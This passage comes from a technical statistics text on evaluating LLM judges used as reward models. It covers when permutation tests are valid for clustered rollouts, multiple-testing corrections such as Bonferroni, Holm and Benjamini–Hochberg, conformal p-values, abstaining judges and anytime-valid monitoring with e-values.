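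Scores for different prompts may not be exchangeable. Suppose a judge gives every answer to an easy prompt a 9 and every answer to a hard prompt a 3. Two answers to the easy prompt followed by two answers to the hard one will always score 9, 9, 3, 3, never 9, 3, 9, 3. Shuffling scores across the prompts therefore compares the real data with data sets that could not have occurred.

Shuffling scores across prompts is legitimate when a developer draws prompts at random and takes one rollout from each, because every score is then an independent draw from the same mixture of easy and hard prompts. With more than one rollout per prompt, the scores are no longer all independent, because rollouts from the same prompt share its difficulty.

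Rollouts from different training checkpoints are not exchangeable, since training changes the policy. An analyst can still shuffle checkpoint labels to test whether two checkpoints produce the same distribution of scores, because under that null hypothesis the two distributions are identical.

A test for association between scores and labels needs only one of the two lists to be exchangeable, as *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* (2014) points out. Scores that cluster by prompt would therefore not invalidate the test if the labels were independent and identically distributed. Correctness labels also cluster by prompt, however, and unrestricted shuffling fails when both lists do. In Landesberg's Chatbot Arena data, differences between prompts accounted for most of the variance in both the scores and the quality labels.

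### What eight rollouts are worth

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly verifier errors cluster. The small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B produced 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, and rule-based programs checked the answers against a key. The correlation between verifier errors on two answers in the same group was 0.530 (95% interval 0.500 to 0.560). Xin calculated that eight such answers carry as much information about the error rate as 1.70 independent ones.

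The correlation depended heavily on the form of the answer:

| Main feature of the answer | Groups | Error correlation within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Text unit, such as "cm" | 2,444 | −0.001 |
| Degree or percent sign | 109 | −0.001 |
| Trailing whitespace | 1,723 | 0.093 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.381 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.469 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.586 |
| Large number | 243 | 0.660 |
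| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.664 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.685 |

The errors Xin measured may be correlated because a checker that cannot parse a square root will fail on all eight answers that contain one. But Xin warns that shared prompt difficulty could produce the same correlation. If a checker errs on 14% of answers to half of the prompts and on 86% of answers to the other half, with independent errors within each prompt, its errors pooled over all prompts have a correlation of about 0.52, close to the one Xin measured. Xin did not separate the two explanations.

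Under either explanation, rollouts for a single prompt remain exchangeable with each other, so a permutation test can validly shuffle them within that prompt. Shuffling rollouts across prompts is invalid in both cases.

The exact figure may not apply to LLM judges, which may behave differently from the rule-based checkers Xin studied. Xin also inferred the errors from the checkers' verdicts and the answer key, without human labels, so some may be correct rejections of wrong answers. An incomplete run with a 7-billion-parameter model gave a higher correlation, 0.657, but that model was also compressed, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

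The figure of 1.70 comes from a standard formula. Suppose k scores for one prompt each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ², because there are k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/k) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Independent scores would give σ²/k. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing k by it gives the effective sample size:

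effective sample size = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 8 and ρ = 0.530, the design effect is 4.71 and the effective sample size is 8/4.71 = 1.70. Increasing k to 64 rollouts raises the effective sample size only to 1.86, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.89. A developer can therefore improve an estimate of a judge's overall error rate more by sampling more prompts than by sampling more rollouts per prompt.

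The effective sample size describes how much a GRPO group adds to an average across prompts. A group of eight with an effective sample size below two can still contain two or more useful comparisons, because an error shared equally by all eight rollouts leaves their advantages unchanged.

### How the wrong shuffle understates the null

Suppose an analyst asks whether a judge makes more errors on algebra than on geometry, with m prompts per topic and k rollouts per prompt. If the topics do not differ, the difference between the two average error rates has variance

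(2σ²/mk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Shuffling individual rollouts across all the prompts breaks up the groups, so the shuffled scores are almost independent. With many prompts, the variance of the null distribution is then only about 2σ²/mk. With Xin's correlation and eight rollouts, the null standard deviation is too small by a factor of √4.71, or 2.17, and a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects about 37% of true null hypotheses. Adding prompts does not help, because the null variance and the true variance shrink at the same rate.

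Shuffling rollouts individually can make the p-value far too small when the judge's verdict depends only on the prompt. For example, a judge might accept every answer to three algebra prompts and reject every answer to three geometry prompts, with four rollouts per prompt. These data contain only six independent verdicts, one per prompt. There are 20 ways to choose which three prompts are labeled algebra, so the p-value is 1/20. Shuffling the labels across all 24 rollouts gives 2,704,156 labelings and a p-value of about 1 in 2.7 million.

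Alve's simulations show the same failure in data with a similar structure, where each person contributed 8 to 30 correlated recordings. Tests that treated the recordings as independent rejected 70% to 80% of true null hypotheses at a nominal 5% level, and increasing the number of people from 20 to 80 did not help. Shuffling labels between people, rather than between individual recordings, lowered the rate to between 2.5% and 10%. The 10% rate came from the smallest studies, and its confidence interval is 3% to 24%, so it is consistent with a true rate of 5%.

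### Judge panels, repeated calls and model updates

Adding judges provides less independent evidence when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation for nine models from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that were each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, the nine judges together provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes.

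Kohli used a permutation test to check whether item difficulty could explain the correlation. The test grouped items by level of human disagreement and shuffled each judge's errors separately within each level. This preserved each judge's error rate and the tendency of all judges to fail on contested items. The shuffled correlations averaged 0.060, and none of the 10,000 reached the observed 0.391. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for a language model, so some of the remaining correlation may still come from difficulty it doesn't capture.

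The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error profiles would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On RewardBench, a set of pairwise answer comparisons that is closer to reward judging, the panel was equivalent to 1.99 independent votes.

When shuffling rollout labels, an analyst should keep each rollout's nine scores together. Swapping scores between judges is valid only if the null hypothesis is that the judges are interchangeable. Kohli's judges differed in accuracy, with error rates from 28% to 36%.

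Repeated calls to one judge add even less. Averaging them removes the noise between calls but leaves any error the judge makes every time. If call noise accounts for 20% of the variance in scores, two calls on the same rollout have a correlation of 0.8, and five calls are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. In the example of six rollouts with three correct, scoring each rollout five times still leaves 20 valid labelings, not the 155 million that come from treating the 30 scores as separate answers. (The earlier test of whether the six rollouts differ at all can shuffle all 30, because its null hypothesis makes them exchangeable.)

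Scores collected over time may not be exchangeable either. If a provider updates the model behind an API, scores from before and after the update may have different distributions. One check is to send the judge the same reference answer every day and test whether the order of the scores matters. The test could compare the correlation between consecutive days' scores with the correlations obtained after shuffling the days. *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in time series, shows that such a test is exact for any measure of serial structure.

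Judges often use only a few distinct scores, so ties are common. Converting scores to ranks and breaking ties by date creates an upward trend within each group of tied scores, and the test is no longer exact. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

Passing the test does not establish that the scores are exchangeable, and *DOMIC* proves that no test on a single sequence can. Averaged over all orderings of a set of scores, a valid test rejects with probability at most α. At least one ordering is therefore rejected with probability at most α, and a judge that always produced that ordering would usually go undetected. It is safer to prevent the problem by scoring everything in a comparison at about the same time and in random order.

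### Shuffling within blocks or moving whole clusters

When some observations depend on each other, the analyst can restrict the shuffle to rearrangements that preserve the dependence. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes within-block shuffling, which rearranges observations inside a block, and whole-block shuffling, which exchanges entire blocks and keeps the order inside each one.

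For judge data the block is usually the prompt, and how to shuffle depends on the label. Correctness varies between rollouts for the same prompt, so the analyst shuffles it within prompts, as in the within-prompt test described earlier. Topic is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so the analyst shuffles it across prompts, keeping each prompt's rollouts together. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends the idea to nested blocks, which would suit a judge that scores each rollout several times.

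Winkler and colleagues developed the method for brain imaging studies that include twins and siblings. In their simulations, unrestricted shuffling remained valid when only one of the two variables depended on family, but not when both did. Restricted shuffling, which preserves family structure, controlled the error rate in both cases. When they tested real data for links between body size and brain structure, unrestricted shuffling found four small regions with apparently significant associations, but none remained significant under restricted shuffling.

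Restricting the permutations slightly reduced the chance of detecting a real effect when the observations were independent. The reduction can be larger with judge data, because a prompt whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong contributes nothing to a within-prompt test. In Xin's data, about 65% of groups received the same reward for all eight answers.

Whole-cluster shuffling allows any dependence inside a cluster, but the clusters must be exchangeable. Picchetti (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments*, proves that such a test is exact for clusters of equal size. If sizes differ, only clusters of the same size can be swapped. A prompt with 8 rollouts should not be swapped with one that has 16, because an average of 16 scores is usually less variable. The number of clusters also limits how small the p-value can be,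 however many rollouts each cluster contains.

### Random assignment and known shifts

Random assignment avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose a developer wants to compare two grading instructions and flips a coin for each prompt to decide which one the judge uses. Under the null hypothesis that the instruction changes no score, the scores are fixed and only the coin flips are random. The test therefore remains valid even if rollouts are correlated or the judge drifts over time.

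The shuffle has to match how the scores were actually randomized. If the developer flipped one coin per prompt, the shuffle has to reassign whole prompts, just as the hospital trial discussed earlier required shuffling the order of wards rather than patients. The null hypothesis is that the instruction changes no score at all, so it is false even when the instruction raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount, for an average effect of zero. Picchetti notes that no randomization test is exact for the weaker hypothesis of zero average effect. A developer can randomize instructions, formatting and reading order, but not whether an answer is correct.

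If the data are not exchangeable but their distribution under the null hypothesis is known, the analyst can weight the shuffles. *Permutation tests of non-exchangeable null models* (2018) shows that weighting by the null density restores an exact test. Suppose the judge accepts one of two answers. Answer A comes from a prompt where 90% of answers pass, and answer B from one where 50% pass. The probability that only A passes is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the probability that only B passes is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The weights are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, whereas an ordinary shuffle would give each outcome a weight of 0.5. (Ramdas and colleagues also allow unequal weights, but theirs determine how often the analyst draws each shuffle, and the data must still be exchangeable.)

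The method is hard to use because it requires knowing those pass rates. A policy gives the probability of each of its own responses, so a developer could in principle calculate weights for a shift between two checkpoints. But the probabilities of long responses can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a few shuffles might have almost all the weight.

### Unequal variances and studentized statistics

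Even with independent scores, a permutation test can give the wrong answer if the question is only whether two means are equal. The test is exact for the null hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. If the distributions have the same mean but different variances, shuffling the scores between samples changes the distribution of the data.

Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, work out the size of the problem. Let one sample have m scores with variance σ₁² and the other n scores with variance σ₂². The difference between their means has variance

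σ₁²/m + σ₂²/n

but in large samples the shuffled differences have variance

σ₁²/n + σ₂²/m

The shuffle in effect pairs each variance with the wrong sample size. The two expressions agree if the sample sizes or the variances are equal.

Suppose a judge scores 200 long answers with a standard deviation of 3 and 1,800 short answers with a standard deviation of 1, and both kinds have the same true mean. The difference in sample means has a standard deviation of 0.21, but shuffling the labels gives 0.10, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects about 36% of the time. If the short answers had the larger spread, the test would almost never reject and could miss a real difference. Ritzwoller and colleagues add that in extreme cases the test can reject in the wrong direction nearly half the time, so the analyst would report that the judge favors the answers it scores lower.

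The remedy is to studentize the statistic, which means dividing the difference by its estimated standard error:

t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/m + s₂²/n)

s₁² and s₂² are the sample variances, which the analyst recalculates for every shuffle. In large samples, the real and shuffled values of t both follow a standard normal distribution when the means are equal, so the test has the right error rate. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) confirms that a studentized test is also exact in samples of any size if the two distributions are identical. There is little reason not to use it for comparing means, but it corrects for correlated rollouts only if the standard error accounts for the clusters.

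### When signs can be flipped

Sign-flip tests have a similar weakness. In the earlier example, a developer added headings to eight answers and recorded how much each score changed. Flipping the signs is valid if each change is distributed symmetrically around zero, meaning that +x is as likely as −x for every x. This symmetry holds if the headings have no effect on the distribution of scores, but an average change of zero doesn't guarantee it.

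Suppose headings lower a score by 1 point with probability 0.9 and raise it by 9 points with probability 0.1. The average change is zero, but all eight scores fall by 1 point with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. When that happens, only two of the 256 sign patterns produce an average as far from zero, so the two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. A developer who tests for a nonzero average effect at the 5% level would wrongly find one in 43% of such experiments.

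This problem shrinks as the sample grows. With many independent changes, the average approximately follows a normal distribution, whatever the shape of the changes' own distribution. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the average of the sign-flipped changes does too. The variance of the flipped values depends on the average squared change, which equals the ordinary variance when the mean is zero, so the two distributions match. In the headings example, the error rate falls from 43% with eight answers to about 7% with 100.

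However, the 100 changes must be independent. If several answers share a prompt, the developer should flip the signs of their changes together, and the large-sample argument then depends on the number of prompts.

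## How can false positives be limited over thousands of scores?

The tests so far evaluate a judge, for example by checking whether its scores are related to correctness. During training, a developer also has to decide which individual responses to reward, often thousands at each step. The developer can use a statistical test for this, with the null hypothesis that the response is wrong. Rejecting the null hypothesis then means rewarding the response, so a wrong response that earns a reward is a false positive for both the test and the judge.

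### Testing a single response

The developer first collects n reference responses that people or an answer key have shown to be wrong, and the judge scores them. The judge then scores a new response. If c of the reference responses score at least as high as the new one, its conformal p-value is

p = (c + 1) / (n + 1)

The developer accepts the response if p is at most α. For example, if three of 99 reference responses score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100, or 0.04, and the response passes at the 5% level.

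The guarantee comes from exchangeability. If a new response is wrong and exchangeable with the reference responses, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 99 reference responses, a p-value of 0.05 or less requires a score in the top five of 100, which such a response has a 5% chance of getting. Ties can only raise the p-value, because c includes reference scores equal to the new one. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, replace the 1 in the numerator with a random number between 0 and 1, which makes the p-value of a null case exactly uniform if there are no ties.

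The conformal method is a permutation test that compares one new response with n wrong ones. It requires only wrong responses and gives a p-value for each new response, whereas shuffling correctness labels requires both correct and wrong responses and gives one p-value for the judge. A judge can do very well on one test and badly on the other. The earlier judge that accepted 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones easily passed the label-shuffling test. But any accepted response ties with half of the wrong answers, so no response can have a conformal p-value below about 0.5.

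Coarse scores cause the same problem in a milder form. If a judge gives full marks to 8% of wrong responses, no response can have a p-value below 0.08, so none can pass a test at the 5% level.

The reference responses must also be exchangeable with the wrong responses that the policy produces now. Wrong responses from an older checkpoint, a different model or easier prompts may score lower than the current ones, which would make the p-values too small. Labeling mistakes are less dangerous, because a correct response marked as wrong will usually score high and make the test stricter.

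Even when these conditions hold, the 5% is an average. If half of the wrong responses are about algebra, the judge might accept 9% of those and 1% of the others. The rate also depends on which reference responses the developer collected. With 99 of them and continuous scores, the true false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level is between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of reference sets. With 999, the range is 3.7% to 6.4%.

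### Why 5% per response is not enough

Suppose a policy produces 10,000 responses to hard prompts, and only 5% of them are correct. The test accepts half of the correct responses and 5% of the wrong ones.

| | Responses | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 250 |
| Wrong | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 725 |

Of the 725 accepted responses, 475 are wrong, which is 66%. The test has done exactly what it promised, but most of the rewards go to wrong responses because there are so many more of them. In general, if a share π of responses is correct and the test accepts a share β of those, the wrong share of accepted responses is

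(1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + πβ]

If half of the responses were correct, the figure for the same test would be 9%. The right value of α therefore depends on how good the policy is, which changes during training.

### Family-wise error and the false discovery rate

Corrections for multiple testing control either the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses, which here is the expected share of wrong responses among the accepted ones.

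The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, by testing each of m hypotheses at level α/m. This chance is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the correction works however the tests depend on each other. For 10,000 responses and α = 0.05, each p-value must be 0.000005 or less. A conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference responses, so the developer would need at least 199,999 of them before the test could accept any response.

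Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) controls the false discovery rate. It also sorts the p-values, then finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Here are ten responses with α = 0.10:

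| k | p-value | Holm limit | BH limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.0111 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.0143 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.0167 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.081 | 0.0200 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.094 | 0.0250 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.0333 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.0500 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.1000 | 0.10 |

Without a correction, seven responses pass. Bonferroni uses a limit of 0.01 for every response and accepts one, while Holm accepts two. BH accepts five, because the fifth p-value is the last one within its limit. These five include the third response, although its p-value is above its own limit of 0.03.

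BH picks the loosest cutoff that keeps the estimated share of errors among the responses that pass at or below α. If all ten responses were wrong, a cutoff of 0.046 would let through 10 × 0.046 = 0.46 of them on average. Five responses passed, so the estimated share of errors is at most 0.46/5, or 9.2%.

In the example with 10,000 responses, BH at 10% would use a cutoff of about 0.0028. If the judge still accepted half of the correct responses, about 250 correct and 26 wrong ones would pass, and 361 reference responses would be enough. But half of the correct responses would have to score higher than 99.7% of the wrong ones, which is a demanding requirement.

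The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure controls the false discovery rate when p-values are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Conformal p-values that share a reference set depend on each other, but Song and colleagues note that using them with BH is common practice in outlier detection, where earlier work has shown that the combination controls the false discovery rate. Rollouts for the same prompt add dependence that those results do not cover. A developer can test one rollout per prompt, or divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of responses tested, which makes BH valid under any dependence. For 10,000 responses, the divisor is about 9.8.

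### What a 10% false discovery rate allows

The false discovery rate is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, averaged over repeated batches, and a batch in which nothing passes counts as zero. This can be misleading in training. If the tasks are so hard that every response is wrong, BH at 10% still meets its guarantee by accepting something in at most about one batch in ten, but every response it accepts over the whole run is wrong.

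Song and colleagues also point out that the share of errors in a given batch can be far above the average, and that the guarantee fails if the developer chooses the level after seeing the results, for instance by raising it from 5% to 10% because too few responses passed. They instead propose an upper bound on the actual share of errors that holds for every cutoff at once with a probability of, say, 90%. The developer can then try any number of cutoffs and check the bound for each.

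The bound relies on the joint distribution of null conformal p-values, which depends only on the number of reference and new cases. We can simulate this distribution by ranking uniform random numbers, without any information about the judge. Song and colleagues developed the method for outlier detection and drug screening. A version for judges would treat wrong responses as the ordinary cases and correct responses as the outliers. The reference and new wrong responses would all have to be exchangeable, so this method also works best with one rollout per prompt.

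### Using the dependence between tests

Family-wise control is too strict for filtering thousands of responses, but it suits an audit that makes a few dozen claims about a judge, where a single false claim could lead to a bad decision. The tests in such an audit are often strongly correlated because they use the same answers. Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, which can lose a lot of power.

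The max-T method learns the dependence from the shuffles:

1. Shuffle the labels, compute the statistic for every test on the same shuffled data, and keep only the largest.
2. Repeat this many times to get a null distribution for the largest statistic.
3. For each test, find the share of labelings, including the real one, whose largest statistic is at least as large as that test's observed statistic. This is its adjusted p-value.

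If every null hypothesis is true, a false positive occurs only when the largest statistic is unusually large, and the null distribution shows how often that happens. The statistics need a common scale, so analysts usually studentize them.

The max-T penalty depends on how much the tests differ. Suppose two judges score the same six answers from the first example, and one gives the original scores, so its p-value is 1/20. Bonferroni doubles this to 2/20. If the other judge gives identical scores, the larger of the two statistics always equals the first judge's, so max-T leaves the p-value at 1/20. If the other judge instead gives 9, 8 and 7 to a different set of three answers, a second labeling also reaches the maximum of 4, and max-T raises the p-value to 2/20.

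The Westfall–Young and Romano–Wolf methods test hypotheses in steps, as Holm's method does. After rejecting the hypothesis with the largest statistic, they remove it and recompute the maximum over the remaining tests, which lowers the threshold for rejecting them. Westfall–Young uses permutations, while Romano–Wolf can also use the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eleven strategies, including no correction, to choose the defaults for a software package called evalstats. The simulations compared every pair among 3 to 20 groups, such as models or prompts, so the largest involved 190 comparisons. The results for four standard corrections on pass/fail data, with a target error rate of 0.05, were:

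| Correction | Family-wise error, 15 items | 100 items | 1,000 items | All sizes | Power to identify the best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.210 |
| Holm | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.219 |
| Hochberg | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.220 |
| BH | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.260 |

Hochberg's method uses the same limits as Holm's but starts from the largest p-value. Power here is how often the best group differed significantly from every other group. All four methods made far fewer errors than the target allows, especially with few items. The corrections are only partly responsible, because the underlying test for pass/fail data rejected just 1.9% of true null hypotheses in Arawjo's simulations of single comparisons.

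BH looks like the best choice in the table because the data contain no real differences. Any rejection is then an error, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, and BH keeps both low. When some differences are real, BH allows more false positives.

For at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends a bootstrap version of Romano–Wolf, which had error rates close to the target and slightly more power than max-T. It was unstable below about 20 items and could fail on pass/fail data when a group had fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. The permutation-based Westfall–Young method was near the target in larger samples, but it was slow and reached an error rate of 0.069 on pass/fail data with 50 items. For small samples, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's method, which improves on Holm by accounting for logical links between hypotheses. If A and B differ, C cannot equal both, so fewer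 null hypotheses can be true at once.

### Judges that abstain

Several methods for LLM judges control the share of errors by discarding verdicts that are too uncertain. They use labeled examples to set the cutoff.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, applied this idea to judges that choose the better of two responses. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two probabilities it gives to the same response. An average near 0.5 means high uncertainty, whether the judge is torn or simply follows the order. The method then picks the loosest uncertainty limit for which the calibration data satisfy

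wrong accepted verdicts + 1 ≤ α × accepted verdicts

With α = 0.10 and 500 accepted verdicts, up to 49 may be wrong.

The experiments tested four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 2,000 human-labeled pairs from each of three benchmarks. Each of 1,000 random splits used half of the pairs for calibration and half for testing. Without abstaining, the judges were wrong on 12.0% to 26.9% of pairs. With a 10% target, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark.

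Limiting false positives reduced coverage, the share of verdicts that the method kept. At the 10% target, coverage ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, to 98.3% for a 32-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench. At a 5% target on MT-Bench, the method kept 1.8% of the smallest judge's verdicts and 7.2% of the largest judge's.

For some judges, the error rate among accepted verdicts can exceed α even when the calibration and new pairs are exchangeable, although Badshah and colleagues state that it cannot. Suppose a judge is wrong on 30% of pairs, and its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors. About 3% of the time, its ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be correct by luck, which is enough for the rule to start accepting verdicts at α = 0.10. Of the new verdicts it then accepts, 30% are wrong. The experimental results are still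 good evidence that the rule limits errors for the judges in the study, whose uncertainty helped predict their errors.

A safer rule requires high confidence that the true error rate is within the limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used the Clopper–Pearson bound, which gives the highest true error rate compatible with the calibration data. At 95% confidence, with 500 accepted verdicts and a 10% target, this bound allows 38 errors, while the SCOPE rule allows 49.

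The judges decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. An uncertain judge received three web search results and tried again, and it abstained if it was still uncertain. The study covered all 32 combinations of four judges, two models that wrote the answers and four datasets. Each combination had 2,000 questions and 100 random splits. The average error was at or below the target in all 32 combinations.

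With a 20% error target, searching the web raised the coverage of one 8-billion-parameter judge on the Natural Questions dataset from 7% to 82%. With a 5% target, however, no configuration kept more than 21% of verdicts, and many kept almost none. The error rates stayed below the target when the researchers repeated the searches on two datasets three months later, even though more than half of the top search results had changed.

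Two details weaken these results. The labels for the main experiments came from another language model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The guarantee applies only to uncertainty limits fixed in advance, but the main experiments used whichever of many pairs of limits gave the highest coverage. Choosing among many pairs creates a multiple-testing problem, and a Bonferroni correction for it cut coverage from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step questions, and from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions. The correction is probably much too strict, because neighboring limits result in nearly the same accepted verdicts.

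A more basic problem with using such a judge for rewards is that its error rate combines wrong answers it calls correct with correct answers it calls wrong, and only the former are false positives. Suppose the judge keeps 1,000 verdicts. It calls 900 answers wrong, with 30 mistakes, and 100 answers correct, with 70 mistakes. Its overall error rate is 10%, but 70% of the answers it would reward are wrong. A developer should therefore calibrate the error rate separately for answers the judge calls correct.

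### Too few comparisons per test

Sometimes each hypothesis has so little data that no p-value can be small. Perets and Mannor (2026), in *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces*, studied this problem with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts. An LLM judge compared responses from 12 challenger models with a fixed baseline. The aim was to find prompts on which the challengers really beat the baseline. The null hypothesis for each prompt was that the judge's preferences are random.

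They used six challengers to test each prompt and the other six to check the result. With six comparisons, the smallest possible p-value in their setup is 1/7, or 0.14, so BH at 10% cannot reject anything. They therefore modeled the number of losses directly, as a mixture of two kinds of prompts. Null prompts are equally likely to have any number of losses from zero to six, while prompts with a real effect are more likely to have few. They used this mixture to estimate the probability that each prompt is null. One rule accepts prompts as long as their average probability of being null stays below 10%. Another estimates the number of errors from prompts with the opposite pattern of wins and losses.

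The two rules accepted 167 and 168 prompts, with a measured false discovery rate of 4.2%. For comparison, Perets and Mannor treated the share of challengers that lost as a p-value and applied BH to it. This accepted 48 prompts, with a measured false discovery rate of 2.1%.

These error rates are hard to trust. The check uses no human labels and counts a prompt as a real effect if the same judge picks most of the other six challengers as winners. If the judge picked each winner by coin flip, 34% of prompts would pass. All six challengers would win only 1.6% of the time, compared with 14% under the model of null prompts.

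The reported settings do not fit the results either. Perets and Mannor estimated that 79% of prompts were null and modeled a challenger's chance of losing on the rest with a Beta(0.8, 1.6) distribution. With those values, even a prompt that all six challengers win has about a two-in-three probability of being null, so the averaging rule should have accepted no prompts. Pooling information across prompts is sensible, but this experiment does not show that it controls errors for LLM judges.

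### Checking at every checkpoint

Testing the judge repeatedly during training also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a developer tests it at each of 20 checkpoints, using fresh data and a 5% level each time. If nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the developer instead adds new data to the old at each check, the tests are correlated and the chance is lower. For a standard test of a mean, it is about 14% after five equally spaced checks and 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% if the checks never stop.

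Bonferroni works if the developer knows the number of checks in advance. E-values are more flexible. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the null. Under the null, the chance that it reaches 1/α is at most α, so an e-value of 20 is significant at the 5% level. The developer can multiply e-values from successive checks, as long as each one has an expected value of at most 1 under the null given everything that came before. The chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is then still at most 5% under the null. Such a test is called anytime-valid because this limit holds however often the developer looks and whenever they stop.

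For example, a developer might want an alarm if the judge's false-positive rate rises above 5%. People label some fresh responses at each checkpoint, one per prompt. The product starts at 1. For each wrong response, the developer multiplies the product by 3 if the judge accepted the response and by 0.895 if the judge rejected it. These factors are the ratios 0.15/0.05 and 0.85/0.95, which compare a false-positive rate of 15% with one of 5%. The average factor is 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1 if the true rate is 5%, and below 1 if the rate is lower. If the rate rises to 15%, the alarm will take about 50 wrong responses on average.

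A test that allows checking the results at any time has somewhat less power. If the judge accepts 6 of the first 40 wrong responses, an ordinary binomial test planned for exactly 40 gives a p-value of 0.014, but the running product is 16.6, still below the threshold of 20.

Permutation p-values can be used in the same kind of product, because 1/(2√p) turns any valid p-value into an e-value. A p-value of 0.01 becomes 5, so two checkpoints with p = 0.01 give a product of 25 and raise the alarm. A p-value of 1 becomes 0.5, so the product tends to shrink while nothing is wrong, and a problem that starts late in training takes longer to detect because the product has to recover first. One remedy is to average several products that start at different checkpoints, counting each as 1 until it starts.

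E-values can also replace p-values within a single batch. The e-BH procedure ranks the m responses in a batch by e-value and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which the kth largest e-value is at least m/(αk). With ten responses and α = 0.10, five can be accepted only if each of those five has an e-value of at least 20. Zhu and Simeone (2026) explain in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* that e-BH controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the tests. It could therefore handle several rollouts per prompt, provided that each e-value is valid on its own.

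Zhu and Simeone use e-BH to let a developer choose the error level after seeing the data. Their method produces increasingly large selections of responses, each with an estimated share of errors, and the developer might take the smallest one with at least 500 responses. The method guarantees that the ratio of the true share to the estimated share is at most 1 on average, but the true share can exceed the estimate in any one batch.

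## How much computation does a null distribution cost?

The amount of computation a null distribution needs depends mostly on whether the shuffle changes the judge's input. Shuffling correctness labels or flipping the signs of score changes requires no new judge calls because it reuses stored scores, but pairing responses with different prompts requires a new call for every new pair.

A training batch of 512 prompts with 8 rollouts each gives 4,096 scores. Shuffling the labels on these scores 999 times takes about four million additions, which a laptop does in well under a second. With 999 shuffles, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.007. If the result is borderline, the analyst can cut the standard error to 0.0007 by running 100,000 shuffles, which still takes very little compute.

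Re-pairing the whole batch once takes 4,096 new judge calls, as many as computing the rewards. The smallest possible p-value from B re-pairings is 1/(B + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 re-pairings, which raises the total number of judge calls to at least 20 times what the rewards alone require.

### A p-value for every response

The amount of computation grows much faster if the developer wants a separate p-value for each response. The null hypothesis is then that the response suits its own prompt no better than it suits others. The judge scores the response under its own prompt and under B other prompts, and the rank of the first score among the others gives the p-value.

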